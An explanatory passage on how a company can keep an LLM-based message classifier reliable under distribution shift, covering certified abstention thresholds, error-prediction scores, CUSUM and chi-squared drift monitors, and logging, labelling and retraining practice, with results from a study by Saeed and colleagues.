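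After fine-tuning and temperature scaling, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.04 on familiar data and between 0.08 and 0.17 in the new domains. The researchers then set both the error target and $\delta$ to 10%. They calibrated most methods on familiar data plus two other datasets, one of science questions and one of emotions in text, as stand-ins for unknown shifts. They trained each model three times and tested it each time in nine environments, for 27 tests per model. They left out the environment with no correct option.

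| Rule | 0.6B: coverage | 0.6B: error rate | 0.6B: tests over target | 4B: coverage | 4B: error rate | 4B: tests over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Conformal sets with a single label | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |

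The learned score was a logistic regression that predicted errors from the highest probability, its lead over the second highest, the entropy and the number of options. It was hardly better than the highest probability alone at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its advantage probably came from taking the number of options into account, which let one threshold work for different tasks, since a highest probability of 0.5 means a tie when there are two options but may be a clear lead when there are 77.

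The learned score was not better for every model. On Phi-4-mini, which comes from another model family and which the researchers did not fine-tune, the highest probability never exceeded the target in nine tests, while the learned score exceeded it twice. In a separate analysis, failures were fewest, 3 and 2 out of 27 for the two Qwen models, when the researchers certified one threshold on familiar data and another on the stand-ins, then applied the stricter one everywhere. They found this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

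Counting how often a system exceeds its target error rate is of little use without knowing its coverage, the share of inputs it answers. With a 5% target, the full SHIFT-JEV system never exceeded the target, but it answered 0% of shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger, because it had too few calibration examples to certify so low an error rate. With a 10% target, it still answered about 60% of the questions when the correct option was missing, and all of those answers were wrong.

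The tests also reused the same questions across training runs, so the 27 tests provide less information than 27 independent ones would. The counts come from models of this size and don't predict how often a much larger model would exceed its target.

### Why distance stayed out of the risk score

An input's distance from the training data can be a misleading predictor of errors. An earlier version of SHIFT-JEV used this distance, and its regression learned from the two stand-in datasets that the model is likely to answer distant inputs wrongly. That was true of the banking requests, which were both distant and difficult. But some requests in the "none of the above" test were distant and easy, and the model gave wrong answers with high confidence to many exam questions that resembled familiar data.

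Distance alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Across targets of 5%, 10% and 20%, adding distance to the other features raised the total number of tests over target from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger. Saeed and colleagues therefore used distance only to choose which threshold to apply to an input, but this made little difference.

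In the study by Kamath and colleagues, passage length helped the error predictor, but it also partly reveals which dataset a question comes from. All five of their unfamiliar datasets were harder than SQuAD, so a sign of unfamiliarity was also a sign of likely error. A company cannot assume that the same will be true of unfamiliar questions about its next product.

### Watching the stream of messages

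A single score may reveal little about one message, but a small change repeated over many messages is easier to detect. One common monitor, CUSUM, keeps a running total. If $z_t$ is the latest message's score, measured in standard deviations from its usual average, then

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-0.5)$$

Ordinary variation keeps returning the CUSUM total to zero, but if scores rise by 1.5 standard deviations, the total grows by about 1 per message until it triggers an alarm. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 shifted ones. CUSUM, applied to either distance or the risk score, detected 97% to 100% of the complete changes to a new domain or to requests outside the known classes, usually within 13 inputs.

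The same monitors detected at most 1% of the changes in label frequency, since each message still looks ordinary and gets its usual confidence. What changes is how often the classifier predicts each label. A chi-squared test compares the count $O_k$ of each predicted label in a recent window with the expected count $E_k$:

$$\chi^2=\sum_k\frac{(O_k-E_k)^2}{E_k}$$

Suppose the classifier normally labels 10 of every 50 messages as returns, but labels 25 of the latest 50 that way. The statistic is 225/10 + 225/40 ≈ 28, well above the 3.84 needed to signal a change in a single test at the 5% level. Because the monitor repeats the test on every new window, the researchers used simulation to set a higher threshold, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of unchanged streams. The test detected 95% of the full changes in label frequency with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36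 inputs. False alarms occurred in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, somewhat above the 5% target.

An alarm does not show whether accuracy has fallen. The uneven news categories set off the label test for both models, but the smaller model was more accurate on them than on familiar data (about 90% against 79%), while the larger model's accuracy fell by 4 points on the more uneven set. In the earlier "refund" example, the same rise in predicted returns could occur with an accuracy of either 78% or 86%.

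Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm is not always enough. On the exam questions, it reduced the share of streams with an error rate above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger. On the "none of the above" requests, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model.

Some changes, such as the new meaning of "the charge" in complaints about a battery, may not set off an alarm, and only correct labels reveal them.

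### Logging, labelling and refitting

For every message, the company should log the date and source, the model and prompt versions, the probability of each label, the OOD score, the threshold used and the final decision. It should log the predicted label even when the system abstains, because the label test uses the predictions for all messages. If someone later redirects a message, the company should log that too.

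People see the messages on which the system abstains, so those get labeled without extra work. The company also needs to label a random sample of forwarded messages every week, even when no alarm has sounded. Otherwise, it would never learn about the 120 unfamiliar messages that passed in the earlier example. It should label a larger sample immediately after an alarm, a product launch, or a change to the model or prompt.

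The sample must be large enough for a good threshold to pass. If a threshold's true error rate is 5% and the target is 10%, it has about a 62% chance of being certified with 100 labelled answers and about a 92% chance with 200. Only messages above the threshold count towards these sample sizes.

If the new labels show an error rate within the target, the company can leave the system alone. If the error rate is too high but the scores still separate right answers from wrong ones, a new threshold may be enough. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that when drift made the model worse, the guarantee held more often if the threshold was recertified in every time window. When the mail changes gradually, each window should contain mostly recent labels, but a shorter window contains fewer labels.

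If no useful threshold passes, or many messages fit no existing label, the company has to retrain the classifier or add a label. It should adopt the new version only if accuracy improves on new messages held out from training and doesn't fall on old ones. In SHIFT-JEV, a similar check on the smaller model rejected an update based on 75 labelled banking requests but accepted one based on 300, which raised accuracy on those requests from 18% to 47%. For the larger model, the check rejected improvements of 2.5 to 7.5 points on financial tweets because 80 held-out examples were too few to confirm them.

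Every update requires a new threshold, which is also unreliable if it is set on a small sample. After the updates, Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds on 160 examples from each source. The smaller model then answered 5 of 400 financial tweets and got 2 wrong, while the larger model answered 22 of 300 and got 6 wrong. The company should also recompute the expected label counts for its chi-squared test, because a retrained classifier may label the same mail differently.
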